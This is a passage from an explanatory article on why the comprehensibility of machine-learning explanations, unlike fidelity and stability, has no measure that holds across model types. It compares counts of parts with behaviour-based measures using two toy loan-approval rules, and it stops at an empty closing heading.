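# Comprehensibility of Machine-Learning Explanations and Why It Has No Measure Common to All Model Types

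## What comprehensibility is and how it differs from fidelity and stability

In machine learning, comprehensibility is how well a given reader understands an explanation of a model. Some researchers call it "understandability", and many call it "interpretability". Other qualities people want in an explanation include fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match those of the model, and stability, which is how little it changes between similar cases. Fidelity and stability have formulas that work for almost any kind of model, but comprehensibility has no accepted formula, so researchers usually compute a proxy that is easy to count, such as the number of rules in a list. Most proxies only make sense for one form of explanation.

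### Models, explanations and two example rules

A model is a function, learned from data, that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. The items in the description are called features. For a loan application, the features might be the applicant's income, years in the current job and record of missed payments, and the prediction might be "approve" or "refuse". Some models are small enough to read, but others, especially neural networks, combine the features through so many internal numbers that nobody can tell from them why an application was refused.

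An explanation is a statement, picture or simple model from which a person can learn how a machine-learning model behaves or why it gave a particular output. In *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, Robnik-Šikonja (2018) separates explanations of a single prediction from explanations of the whole model, which usually combine many explanations of single predictions. A common kind of explanation is a surrogate, a simple model that people are shown because it imitates the complex one.

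Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that researchers recognise only a few model classes (families of models with the same form) as simple enough to read. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes/no decision, it compares the total with a threshold. The sign and size of each contribution show which way and how strongly it affected the total. In a decision tree, the reader starts at the top with a test on one feature and follows the matching branches from test to test until a leaf gives the prediction. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first rule whose conditions hold decides the case. As Guidotti and colleagues point out, this means that nobody can interpret the fifth rule alone, because it applies only where the first four have failed.

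Two toy loan rules will serve as examples from here on. Both work on conditions that an applicant either meets or doesn't.

- **Rule A**: approve the loan if at least three of five conditions hold.
- **Rule B**: if condition 1 holds, look at condition 2, otherwise look at condition 3. Approve if the condition looked at holds.

Specialists call Rule A an m-of-n rule. It can also be written as a linear model that gives one point for each condition met and approves at three points. Writing it as ordinary if-then rules takes ten rules, one for each way of picking three conditions out of five. A decision tree that tests one condition at a time needs 20 leaves. All these versions give the same answer for every applicant.

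Rule B is a natural decision tree, with three tests and four leaves, but no linear model can reproduce it. The rule approves an applicant who meets only conditions 1 and 2, and one who meets only condition 3. It refuses an applicant who meets only conditions 1 and 3, and one who meets only condition 2. Between them, the two approved applicants meet each condition exactly once, and so do the two refused applicants. The two pairs therefore have the same total score whatever the weights, so no threshold can separate the approved applicants from the refused ones.

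### Where the demand came from

*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, traces the demand for comprehensible models to the early days of machine learning and cites Ryszard Michalski's work of 1983. In *A theory and methodology of inductive learning*, Michalski (1983) treated learning as a search through symbolic descriptions, a form people can at least read. Michalski and Kaufman (1997), in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, later explicitly required that domain experts find the descriptions easy to understand.

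Donald Michie, another early figure in the field, went further in 1988 and included human comprehension in his criteria for machine learning. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes the three criteria. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to state what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the data.

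According to Muggleton and colleagues, definitions of machine learning from the 1990s tended to keep predictive accuracy and drop Michie's second axis, comprehensibility, because only accuracy was easy to measure. They think this ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. They advocate symbolic learning themselves, so their account is not neutral, but it is plausible, since researchers who rank methods by score will neglect a quality they cannot score.

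Neural networks renewed the demand for comprehensibility because they predicted well but were hard to read. In the mid-1990s, Thrun already called this a frequent complaint in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. He and many others responded with rule extraction, which derives a compact set of readable rules from a trained network. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed these methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* and argued that networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to provide explanations. Their survey also gave the field a checklist for comparing extraction methods, which the online overview *Understanding the data* summarises. The methods differ in expressive power (what types of rule they can produce), translucency (how much they use the network's internal structure) and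 the quality of their rules, which covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency.

By 1995 fidelity and comprehensibility appeared on the same list, but they proved hard to measure in the same way. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, a program that queries a trained network and builds a decision tree from the answers. They reported fidelity as a percentage, but they called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted the nodes and symbols in the tree instead.

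### The list of properties

*Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, 2018) includes all six of the 1995 terms in its list of properties. The list is best known through the chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. Four of the properties belong to the method that produces explanations. Expressive power and translucency have the same meanings as before. Portability is the range of models the method can handle, and algorithmic complexity is how much computing it takes. A method that only changes inputs and observes outputs has no translucency and is therefore highly portable. Such methods are model-agnostic, meaning they apply to any model class.

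The other nine belong to the individual explanation.

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well does the explanation predict new cases? |
| Fidelity | How closely do its predictions match the model's? |
| Consistency | Do different models that predict alike get similar explanations? |
| Stability | Within one model, do similar cases get similar explanations? |
| Comprehensibility | How well do people understand it? |
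| Certainty | Does it reflect how sure the model is? |
| Degree of importance | Does it show which features or parts matter most? |
| Novelty | Does it show when a case lies far from the training data? |
| Representativeness | How many cases does it cover? |

Molnar concedes that it is unclear how to measure several of these properties. He writes that comprehensibility looks like just one among many, "but it is the elephant in the room". He mentions two possible measures, the size of the explanation and how well people can predict the model's behaviour from it. He adds that the features themselves have to make sense to the reader. A two-line rule about an obscure transformation of income may be harder to follow than a longer rule about income.

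### Fidelity

Write *f* for the model and *g* for the explanation, and take *n* cases *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } g(x_i) = f(x_i)}{n}$$

Fidelity is calculated like accuracy, except that, as Guidotti and colleagues explain, the explanation's predictions are compared with the model's output, right or wrong, instead of with the truth. An explanation therefore gains fidelity by copying the model's mistakes. In Craven and Shavlik's experiment on heart-disease records, the network classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly and the tree extracted from it 81.8%, while the two agreed on 94.1%. Across their four data sets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

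Suppose the bank's model is Rule A, and someone offers a shorter surrogate that approves anyone who meets at least two of the first three conditions. Five yes/no conditions make 32 possible applicants, few enough to check by hand. We can sort them by how many of the first three conditions they meet.

| Of the first three, the applicant meets | Number of applicants | Surrogate | Rule A | Agreements |
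|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | refuse | refuse | 4 |
| one | 12 | refuse | approve only if conditions 4 and 5 both hold | 9 |
| two | 12 | approve | refuse only if conditions 4 and 5 both fail | 9 |
| all three | 4 | approve | approve | 4 |

The total is 26 out of 32, a fidelity of 81%. A cruder surrogate, "approve if condition 1 holds", agrees with Rule A on 22 of the 32, or 69%.

This calculation does not depend on how the rules are written. Rule A has 100% fidelity to the bank's model whether it is written as one line, a points score, ten if-then rules or a tree with 20 leaves, because the outputs are the same. The calculation also does not depend on the type of model being explained. TREPAN only queries the network, without examining its internal structure, and Craven and Shavlik noted that the program could do the same with other opaque systems.

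Measuring fidelity involves some choices. One is which cases to use and how to weight them. The 81% treats all 32 kinds of applicant as equally common, but if none of the six kinds that cause disagreement ever applies, the surrogate matches the model on every actual applicant. Another choice arises when the explanation makes no predictions. Many popular methods return a feature attribution, which is a list with one number per feature for its share in the output. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe the common workaround, which is to keep the features that the explanation marks as important, reset the rest to a baseline value, and run the model on the result. The analyst has to pick the baseline. But once two people agree on these choices, they will compute the same fidelity, and neither has to read the explanation.

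### Stability

For stability the standard idea comes from calculus: divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, take the largest such ratio in a small neighbourhood of the case. With *E*(*x*) for the explanation of case *x*, and double bars for distance,

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

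A high value means low stability. For features that cannot change by tiny amounts, such as yes/no conditions, the comparison uses only similar cases in the available data.

Their results show why this number is useful. They took a photograph of a bull mastiff and searched for a slightly altered copy that would change the explanation as much as possible. The copy looks the same to the eye, and the network gave it the same label with almost the same probability, 0.7307 against 0.7308, but the two maps of important pixels were remarkably different. A user who assumed that one picture's map held for the other would have been wrong.

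The same thing happens on a small scale with Rule A. Robnik-Šikonja describes a method called EXPLAIN that scores each feature by the model's output minus the average output when that feature's value is unknown. Suppose each condition holds for half of all applicants, and one applicant meets only conditions 1, 2 and 3. Rule A approves the loan (output 1). If condition 1 is hidden, Rule A approves the loan half the time, so that condition scores 0.5, as do conditions 2 and 3. Conditions 4 and 5 score 0 because approval doesn't depend on them. The explanation is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). If the applicant also meets condition 4, the loan is still approved, but no single condition is decisive, so the explanation becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The input has moved by a distance of 1 and the explanation by about 0.87, a ratio of about 0.87.

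Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the number only to compare methods, so 0.87 can't be judged good or bad on its own. The maximum in the formula is larger, about 1.41, and comes from neighbours who no longer meet one of their three conditions and so lose the loan. Their explanations ought to change. Molnar exempts such cases by asking for similar explanations only where the prediction has not changed much. Giving every applicant the same explanation would also produce perfect stability, so Subhash and colleagues recommend maximising stability only under a constraint on fidelity. An explanation of the whole model is the same for every input, so it cannot vary between neighbours.

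### Why comprehensibility is different

An analyst can compute fidelity by comparing the model's outputs with the explanation's, but to judge comprehensibility, the analyst needs to see the explanation as the reader will see it and know something about the reader.

The form matters because explanations with identical outputs can be written in very different ways. Few people would find the 20-leaf tree as easy to understand as "at least three of five", but it is difficult to say how much harder the tree is, or whether the ten if-then rules are easier or harder than the tree. Guidotti and colleagues write that even when a tree and a set of rules are equivalent, judging which is more complex can be very subjective.

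Piltaver and colleagues repeat the saying that comprehensibility is "in the eye of the beholder" and call the concept ill-defined. Guidotti and colleagues write that domain experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model to a small one, and that somebody who must decide during a disaster needs a simpler explanation than a loan officer who has more time. Only a few of the works they reviewed took the user's expertise into account, and none ran real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation. Researchers who define comprehensibility exactly tend to include the user in the definition. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) define one model as more comprehensible than another for a given task if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. Because this definition depends on users'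 mistakes, comprehensibility in this sense cannot be calculated from the model's outputs.

Formulas for comprehensibility that don't involve people tend to measure size. Subhash and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as the mental effort it takes to understand, rather than its length, but they report that the computational definitions in the literature come down to various notions of size.

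The division between comprehensibility and the mathematical measures, fidelity and stability, is not clean, though, because measuring stability also depends on the form of the explanation. The numerator of the stability formula is a distance between two explanations. Two lists of five numbers can be subtracted, but two decision trees can't be compared this way until somebody defines a distance between trees. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want an explanation to stay stable around a case whether it is a picture, a tree or a linear model, but every method they tested returns a list of numbers. Even for lists, the distance can be defined in several ways, and Subhash and colleagues collect versions that compare the ranking of the features, the overlap between the top few, or the angle between the two lists. Units matter too. Stating the EXPLAIN scores for Rule A in percentage points instead of fractions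 raises the ratio from 0.87 to 87, with no change in what the applicant learns. Because methods differ in this way, Subhash and colleagues warn that raw stability scores are hard to compare across them, and they point to a version that uses percentage changes as a repair.

That repair works because stability always compares explanations from the same method. These have the same form, so the analyst can choose a distance that suits that form and adjust the units afterwards. With comprehensibility, people most want to compare explanations of different forms. A bank deciding whether to show its customers a points table, a decision tree or a short list of rules gains little from a scale that can only rank trees.

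Of the two example rules, Rule A has five conditions and Rule B has three. With Rule A the reader only has to count, while with Rule B the answer to one condition determines which of the others matters. To decide which rule is easier to understand, and by how much, some researchers would count the parts, while others would accept only an answer that came from testing people. The underlying question, on which the field is divided, is whether a single measure of comprehensibility can hold for every model class.

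## The view that counting parts is enough

On this view, an explanation with fewer parts is easier to understand, so a researcher can measure comprehensibility by counting the weights in a linear model, the rules in a list or the leaves of a tree. Researchers call a model with few parts "sparse". Hardly any of them think size alone determines comprehensibility. Even Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), whose *Interpretable Machine Learning* makes one of the best cases for sparse models, write that model builders would not generally equate sparsity with interpretability. They claim that sparsity is usually part of what makes a model interpretable when the data is a table in which each feature means something on its own, such as age or income. This generally isn't true for photographs, because using only a few pixels doesn't make an image classifier easier to understand.

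### The case for size

A program can count the leaves of a decision tree instantly, and two laboratories that count the same tree get the same number. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that tests with people take time and money and often need an ethics board's approval.

The bigger advantage is that an algorithm can use the count while it builds the model. Rudin and colleagues describe methods that search for the decision tree with the lowest value of

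$$\text{error on the training data} + C \times \text{number of leaves}$$

The user chooses *C*, the penalty for each leaf. At *C* = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than one case in a hundred. The search may cover far more candidate trees than any panel of readers could rate.

Minimising the formula above can also improve accuracy. CART, a standard method from the 1980s, grows a tree from the top down and never revises a bad split. On a classic test problem called Monk 2, it produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of new cases correctly. GOSDT, a newer method that minimises the formula, found a tree with 9 leaves that classified 73.2% correctly.

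Size also matters to the people who read the model. Rudin and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, but their practical arguments don't depend on it. A small model is easier to troubleshoot and leaves less room for typing errors. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, could require more than 130 variables, and mistyped entries have affected its output. Some doctors and justice officials also need to memorize their model, so it must be short.

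Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies like these most appropriate once somebody has shown, for instance by experiment, that people understand the class of model in question. There is some evidence of this for trees and linear models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues had 1,000 people work through models by hand, and the results fit the common belief that both kinds are readable. This supports counting leaves to compare one tree with another, but not to compare a tree with a different type of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical past cases to which it likens a new one).

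### What gets counted

For a linear model, the usual count is the number of features with non-zero weights, or coefficients. The count does not depend on the size of the weights. Rudin and colleagues show a screening score for sleep apnoea with the points 4, 4, 2, 2 and −6, and note that the arithmetic would be harder with 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8. Both versions have five non-zero weights, so their count is the same. Designers of such scores therefore add a separate requirement, such as that every weight be a whole number between −10 and 10.

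Rule sets can be measured in more ways, since a researcher can count the rules, the conditions in each rule (its length), or the conditions in the whole set. In *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, Margot and Luta (2020) use the sum of all rule lengths, which they call the "interpretability index". They divide the smallest index among the algorithms compared by the index of the algorithm being scored. This gives a score between 0 and 1, and the simplest algorithm always gets 1. A rule set with four conditions in total scores 1 if the only other model has 30, but 0.25 if a model with a single condition is added. Margot and Luta say that their overall score, which also includes accuracy and stability, makes sense only within the set of algorithms compared. An absolute version would need a threshold, which they suggest setting by asking people how large a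 rule set they would accept.

The common counts for a decision tree are the number of leaves, the number of nodes (leaves plus tests), and the depth, which is the largest number of tests on any path from top to leaf. For a neural network, *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the count as the total number of parameters.

All these counts describe the whole model, but a reader deciding one case may need only a small part of it. Guidotti and colleagues make this point about ordered rule lists, where a reader may need only the first rule for one applicant but every rule for another. They suggest that the average number of conditions checked per case would be a more accurate measure.

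A measure called CREP (Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability) develops the same idea so that different kinds of rule set can be compared. It comes from *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024):

$$\text{CREP} = \sum_{\text{rules } r} (\text{conditions in } r) \times (\text{share of training cases covered by } r)$$

If the rules come from a tree, each case matches exactly one, and CREP is the average number of tests on the way to a leaf. In an ordered list, each rule's count also includes the conditions of all the rules before it. In an unordered set with a final "otherwise" rule, that rule's count includes the conditions of all the others.

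The adjustment can reverse a ranking, as in the paper's example using German credit records. RuleCOSI+, a program that condenses many trees into one short list, produced two rules of three conditions each and an "otherwise". They cover 32.9%, 28.3% and 38.8% of cases, so CREP is 3 × 0.329 + 6 × 0.283 + 6 × 0.388, or about 5.0. Re-RX with J48graft, which extracts rules from a neural network, produced nine rules with at most two conditions each, for a CREP of about 1.5. The same pattern appears in the averages over ten data sets, where RuleCOSI+ had the fewest rules of the five methods tested (2.97) and the worst CREP (3.66), while Re-RX with J48graft had 6.90 rules and a CREP of 1.67.

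The paper favors CREP for deciding whether the list with three rules or the one with nine is easier to understand, but its evidence is the authors' own reading of two sets of example rules. CREP also counts every condition of every failed rule, although a reader can stop checking a rule as soon as one condition fails. It can compare lists with trees, which few counts can do, but it cannot score a linear model, which contains no rules.

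### Current practice

Counting parts is still the normal procedure. Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues (2021) surveyed the available metrics in *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* and found that the numerical metrics for explanations that are themselves models mostly measure simplicity. They also concluded that no metric can be applied to every explanation method.

In the benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. Nine of the methods predict numbers and seven predict yes or no. The researchers compared accuracy and training time across all the methods for a task, but compared interpretability only within a model family, counting non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees. They did not compare interpretability between families because they saw no consistent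 and objective way to do it.

Counting parts is informative when the models belong to the same family. Lasso, a version of linear regression that pushes weights to zero, used fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression with no significant difference in accuracy. GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the standard method, though they were slightly less accurate and took about a hundred times as long to train. The benchmark capped standard trees at a depth of 6 because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. That seems right, since a tree with a thousand nodes is obviously hard to read.

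Billa and colleagues report part counts for three linear methods and two tree methods. Because of this restriction, they give no interpretability figure for the most accurate method overall, the Explainable Boosting Machine, which draws a curve for each feature and adds up the results. Readers therefore can't tell from the benchmark how much comprehensibility they would lose by choosing that method for its accuracy.

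### Counting Rule A and Rule B

Rule A requires at least three of five conditions for approval. Rule B requires condition 2 if condition 1 holds, and condition 3 otherwise. These rules show why Billa and colleagues were right to stop where they did. The table treats all combinations of conditions as equally common. The rule versions list only the approvals, in numerical order, and end with "otherwise refuse".

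| Form | Count | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Non-zero coefficients | 5 | impossible |
| If-then rules | Rules | 10 | 2 |
| If-then rules | Total conditions (interpretability index) | 30 | 4 |
| If-then rules | CREP, as an ordered list | 21.7 | 3.5 |
| Decision tree | Tests (splits) | 19 | 3 |
| Decision tree | Leaves | 20 | 4 |
| Decision tree | Nodes | 39 | 7 |
| Decision tree | Depth | 5 | 2 |
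| Decision tree | Average tests per applicant (CREP) | 4.1 | 2 |

Any decision tree for Rule A has at least 20 leaves. Each path to an "approve" leaf is an approval rule, and Rule A needs at least ten of those. Rule A refuses when at least three conditions fail, which requires at least ten "refuse" leaves as well. This is a case of a general inequality in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (2020): the smallest tree has at least as many leaves as the total number of rules in the smallest rule set for "yes" and the smallest rule set for "no".

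If the bank writes its policies as trees or if-then rules, Rule B is simpler, with a fifth as many leaves or if-then rules as Rule A. If it writes them as points tables, Rule A takes five equal weights and a threshold, and Rule B can't be written. Which rule is simpler therefore depends on the form, even though the form doesn't change what either rule decides.

We could instead take each rule in the form that suits it best and compare five weights with three splits. That comparison needs an exchange rate. If a split is as easy to follow as a weight, Rule B wins. If it is twice as hard, Rule A wins. One might hope to get the rate from rules that can be written both ways, but they disagree:

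- "At least two of three" takes 3 weights or 5 splits, which is 1.7 splits per weight.
- "At least three of five" takes 5 weights or 19 splits, which is 3.8.
- "At least four of seven" takes 7 weights or 69 splits, which is 9.9.

The rate keeps climbing as the rules get longer, and Rule B gives no rate at all.

The same problem affects training. Suppose a bank wants a model of Rule A and trains it to minimize the error rate plus a penalty of *C* = 0.02 per part. As a linear model, the full rule has no errors and five terms, for a total of 0.10, and dropping any term raises the total. As a tree, the full rule has no errors but needs 20 leaves, for a total of 0.40. The crude tree "approve if condition 1 holds" gets 31% of applicants wrong but has only two leaves, so its total is about 0.35, which beats the correct tree. The same penalty would therefore lead the bank to keep its policy when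 training a linear model but discard it when training a tree.

Even converting between rules and trees preserves size in only one direction. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) notes that a tree can be turned into a rule set with no more rules than the tree has leaves. No rule will be longer than the tree is deep. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) studies classifiers in which short rules can justify every "yes" and every "no", and finds that some of them need a tree deeper than those rules are long. For example, two conditions are always enough to justify the answer to "at least two of three", but a tree needs a depth of 3 because the first two conditions it checks may be one true and one false.

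A linear model can express Rule B if we add new features. The model gives one point if condition 3 holds, adds one if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, subtracts one if conditions 1 and 3 both hold, and approves at one point. This reproduces Rule B exactly with three coefficients, fewer than Rule A's five. But I doubt that many applicants would work out from these scores that condition 1 decides which other condition matters. Rule B contains an interaction (the effect of one feature depends on the value of another), and the new features hide it in the arithmetic. Billa and colleagues met the same problem with polynomial regression, which adds products of features to a linear model. They call it inherently less transparent than a purely linear model, even apart from its number of terms. So counting parts can mislead even within one model family when the parts are of different kinds.

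### When the model class comes first

Defenders of counting can reply that people rarely face this comparison, because they choose a type of model for other reasons and then only need to know which tree is smaller or which points table is shorter.

Counting parts is often enough because the form of the model is already settled. Rudin and colleagues treat the form as a constraint set by the field of use. In one of their examples, a hospital wants a tree for assigning treatments, because each test is a question that staff can ask the patient and each leaf can name a different treatment. A doctor who must estimate a risk at the bedside without a computer wants a short points table. The data can also determine the form. Rudin and colleagues recommend trees and rules for categories with complicated interactions, which points tables handle badly, so a lender whose data behave like Rule B has to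 drop the points table even if its customers would prefer one. In these situations, a count within one class gives the user most of the information they need, provided that the parts are of a similar kind and people can read models of that class.

The reply fails when the form hasn't been chosen yet. A surrogate for a neural network can be a tree, a rule list or a linear model, and nothing about the network favors one of them. A bank choosing how to explain refusals to its customers faces the same problem, as does a researcher who claims that a new type of model is easier to understand than a tree. Rudin and colleagues recommend building many interpretable models and letting experts in the field choose among them, since their reasons help to refine the definition of interpretability for that problem. If the candidates include both trees and points tables, the experts have to choose between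 forms, which they can't do by counting parts. The hospital also chose a form without counting leaves, when it decided that a series of questions would suit its staff.

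## The view that a model's behaviour gives a measure for every model class

A bank choosing between a decision tree and a points table can't decide by counting parts, because the two have no parts in common. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, Bibal and Frénay describe an alternative that grades whole classes, giving each up to three points for general abilities such as selecting features. Every model in a class gets the same grade, so a tree with four leaves scores no better than one with 400.

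Another approach is to measure only a model's behaviour and ignore its parts. Every model turns a case into a prediction, so a quantity that depends only on predictions exists for every model class. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, proposed three such quantities: how many features a model uses, how strongly they interact, and how complicated the effect of each feature is on its own. They knew of no earlier model-agnostic measures of these properties.

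### Splitting a model's predictions

The measures rest on functional decomposition, which rewrites a prediction function as a sum of simpler functions. For a model *f* with features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on,

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

The constant *f*₀ is the average prediction. Each *f*ⱼ is a main effect, the effect of one feature on its own. The remaining terms are interactions between pairs or larger groups of features. *GRANITE* (2026) notes that the method has a long history in statistics. It works for a neural network as well as for a tree because it uses only the function's values.

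There are many ways to split the same function into main effects and interactions. *Functional Decomposition*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of a model that multiplies two positive features. The formula looks like pure interaction, but raising either feature always raises the prediction, so it would be odd to deny that each has an effect of its own. Without further constraints, one could set every main effect to zero and call the whole function an interaction.

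Molnar and colleagues use accumulated local effects (ALE) to determine the split. To find the effect of income, an analyst divides incomes into narrow bands, changes each case's income from the bottom of its band to the top, and averages the resulting changes in the prediction within each band. The analyst then adds up these averages from the lowest band upwards to get a curve, and shifts it so that its mean is zero. A yes/no condition has only one step, from "fails" to "holds". The method takes little computing and doesn't require knowing how all the features vary together.

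Rule A approves a loan if at least three of five conditions hold. If each condition holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others, then half of all applicants get the loan, so the constant is 1/2. Of those who meet condition 1, 11 in 16 get the loan, compared with 5 in 16 of those who don't. Condition 1 therefore adds 3/16 when it is met and subtracts 3/16 when it isn't, and so does each of the other four. For an applicant who meets exactly three conditions, the constant and the main effects add up to 11/16, but Rule A's output is 1, and the remaining 5/16 comes from interactions.

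### The three measures

The number of features used (NF) counts the features that can change the prediction. The analyst draws some cases from the data, gives each a different value of one feature, and checks whether any prediction changes. With Rule A, changing condition 1 alters the decision only if exactly two of the other four conditions hold, which is true of 3 applicants in 8, so a sample of ten applicants would miss the feature less than 1% of the time. When Molnar and colleagues tried the procedure on housing data, it was always right for linear models. For trees it was off by 0.28 features on average with 10 samples and by 0.02 with 50, and it made no errors with 500.

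Interaction strength (IAS) is the share of the variation in the predictions that the main effects miss. Write *m*(*x*) for the constant plus all the main effects:

$$\text{IAS} = \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - m(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - f_0\right)^2}$$

A model without interactions has an IAS of 0. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that when features are independent, the variance divides exactly among the main effects and interactions. This makes the IAS of the two loan rules easy to work out by hand.

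Rule A's output is always 1/2 away from its average, so its variance is 1/4, or 64/256. Each main effect contributes (3/16)², or 9/256, and the five together contribute 45/256. That leaves 19/256 for the interactions, so the IAS is 19/64, about 0.30.

Rule B depends on condition 2 if condition 1 holds and on condition 3 otherwise. Meeting either condition 2 or condition 3 raises the chance of approval from 1/4 to 3/4, so each has a main effect of plus or minus 1/4 and contributes 1/16 to the variance. Condition 1 contributes nothing, because half the applicants get the loan whether or not they meet it. The main effects explain 1/8 out of a total variance of 1/4, so the IAS is 0.5.

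Main effect complexity (MEC) describes the shapes of the ALE curves. The analyst approximates each curve with straight segments, adding segments until they explain at least 95% of the curve's variation. The curve's score is the number of segments, plus the number that slope, minus one. A straight line scores 1, a curve that rises and then goes flat scores 2, and a staircase with four steps scores 3. The model's MEC is the average score over its features, with more weight on features whose curves vary more. A yes/no condition always scores 1, so both loan rules have an MEC of 1.

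| Measure | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| NF | 5 | 3 |
| IAS, if each condition holds for 50% of applicants | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| IAS, if each condition holds for 90% of applicants | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| MEC | 1 | 1 |

Rule B uses fewer features but has stronger interactions, at 50%. Molnar and colleagues don't combine the three measures into one, so the table doesn't show which rule is simpler.

At 90% the order of the IAS scores reverses, although neither rule has changed. Nine applicants in ten now meet condition 1, so Rule B mostly amounts to checking condition 2. Rule A now refuses fewer than 1% of applicants, and only when at least three conditions fail together, a pattern that the separate effects capture badly. Fidelity also depends on which cases the analyst uses, but it seems strange for a measure of comprehensibility to rank two written rules in the opposite order because the bank has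 attracted better applicants.

The analyst must also choose which output to use. Rule A's points total has an IAS of 0 because it is a plain sum, while its decision has an IAS of 0.30. Molnar and colleagues allow *f* to be a classification score, so anyone comparing a points table with a tree must check that both IAS values are for the same kind of output.

### Results across model classes

Molnar and colleagues scored seven kinds of model on four data sets. The table gives some of their results for the superconducting materials data, which has 81 features, and the abalone (sea snail) data, which has eight. A support vector machine is a flexible model. Like a random forest, which averages many trees, it is too complicated to read.

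| Data | Model | Squared error | NF | IAS | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductivity | Tree of depth 2 | 417.6 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Superconductivity | Linear model | 337.4 | 81 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Superconductivity | Random forest | 167.4 | 81 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Abalone | Tree of depth 2 | 6.7 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Abalone | Support vector machine | 4.6 | 8 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Abalone | Random forest | 4.6 | 8 | 0.30 | 1.7 |

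The abalone results are good evidence for the measures. The support vector machine and the random forest are equally accurate, and counting their parts gives no way to choose between them. Molnar and colleagues suggest preferring the support vector machine, since its interactions are weaker and a single number can describe each of its main effects.

The small trees are more awkward. The superconductivity tree has at most four leaves, and a person could follow it in seconds. Its IAS of 0.22 is almost as high as that of the random forest, while the linear model with 81 features scores a perfect 0. NF does favour the tree, by 3 to 81. On the abalone data, however, the small tree has an NF of 1 and an MEC of 3.0, well above the random forest's 1.7. This follows from the definition, because a tree with four leaves that tests only one feature is a staircase with four steps. (The tree's IAS of 0.02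 is presumably an estimation error, since a single feature has nothing to interact with.)

The measures can also guide the choice of a model. Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines, trying 500 settings across six model classes. They minimised prediction error, NF, IAS and MEC at the same time. The search ended with 27 models, and in any pair of them, each was better than the other in at least one respect. The models' average errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.63 on a quality scale from 0 to 10, and their IAS from 0 to 0.71.

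The most accurate of the 27 models was a set of boosted trees (many small trees that correct one another's errors), with 11 features and an IAS of 0.64. Keeping IAS to 0.2 or below raised the lowest error to 0.52. Requiring an MEC of 1 raised it to 0.58, for a support vector machine that used all 11 features without any interaction. Among models with at most seven features, the best was a single tree that used four and had an error of 0.59. A user can see from these figures how much accuracy is lost with each kind of simplicity, but someone still has to choose a model.

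### Two forms, one score

The main objection is that a measure of behaviour doesn't depend on the form of an explanation. Like fidelity, the three measures are the same for any two forms that always give the same output, so Rule A scores 5, 0.30 and 1 however the bank writes it. A decision tree and the equivalent table also get identical scores, though people may find one easier to use. If they do, no measure of this kind can measure comprehensibility.

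Molnar and colleagues concede that their measures "ignore the structure of the model", such as whether a tree can represent it, and that short trees can score badly as a result. The three scores also don't show how many levels the four-feature tree in the wine search has, though the search settings let it grow up to 14 levels deep.

Bibal and Frénay had suggested three years earlier that comparing the interpretability of models may not make sense. On this view, people can only compare representations of models, or even only particular ways of displaying them. The bank's choice between a tree and a points table is a choice between representations, and when both would approve the same applicants, NF, IAS and MEC can't help the bank choose.

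### What the measures were meant to predict

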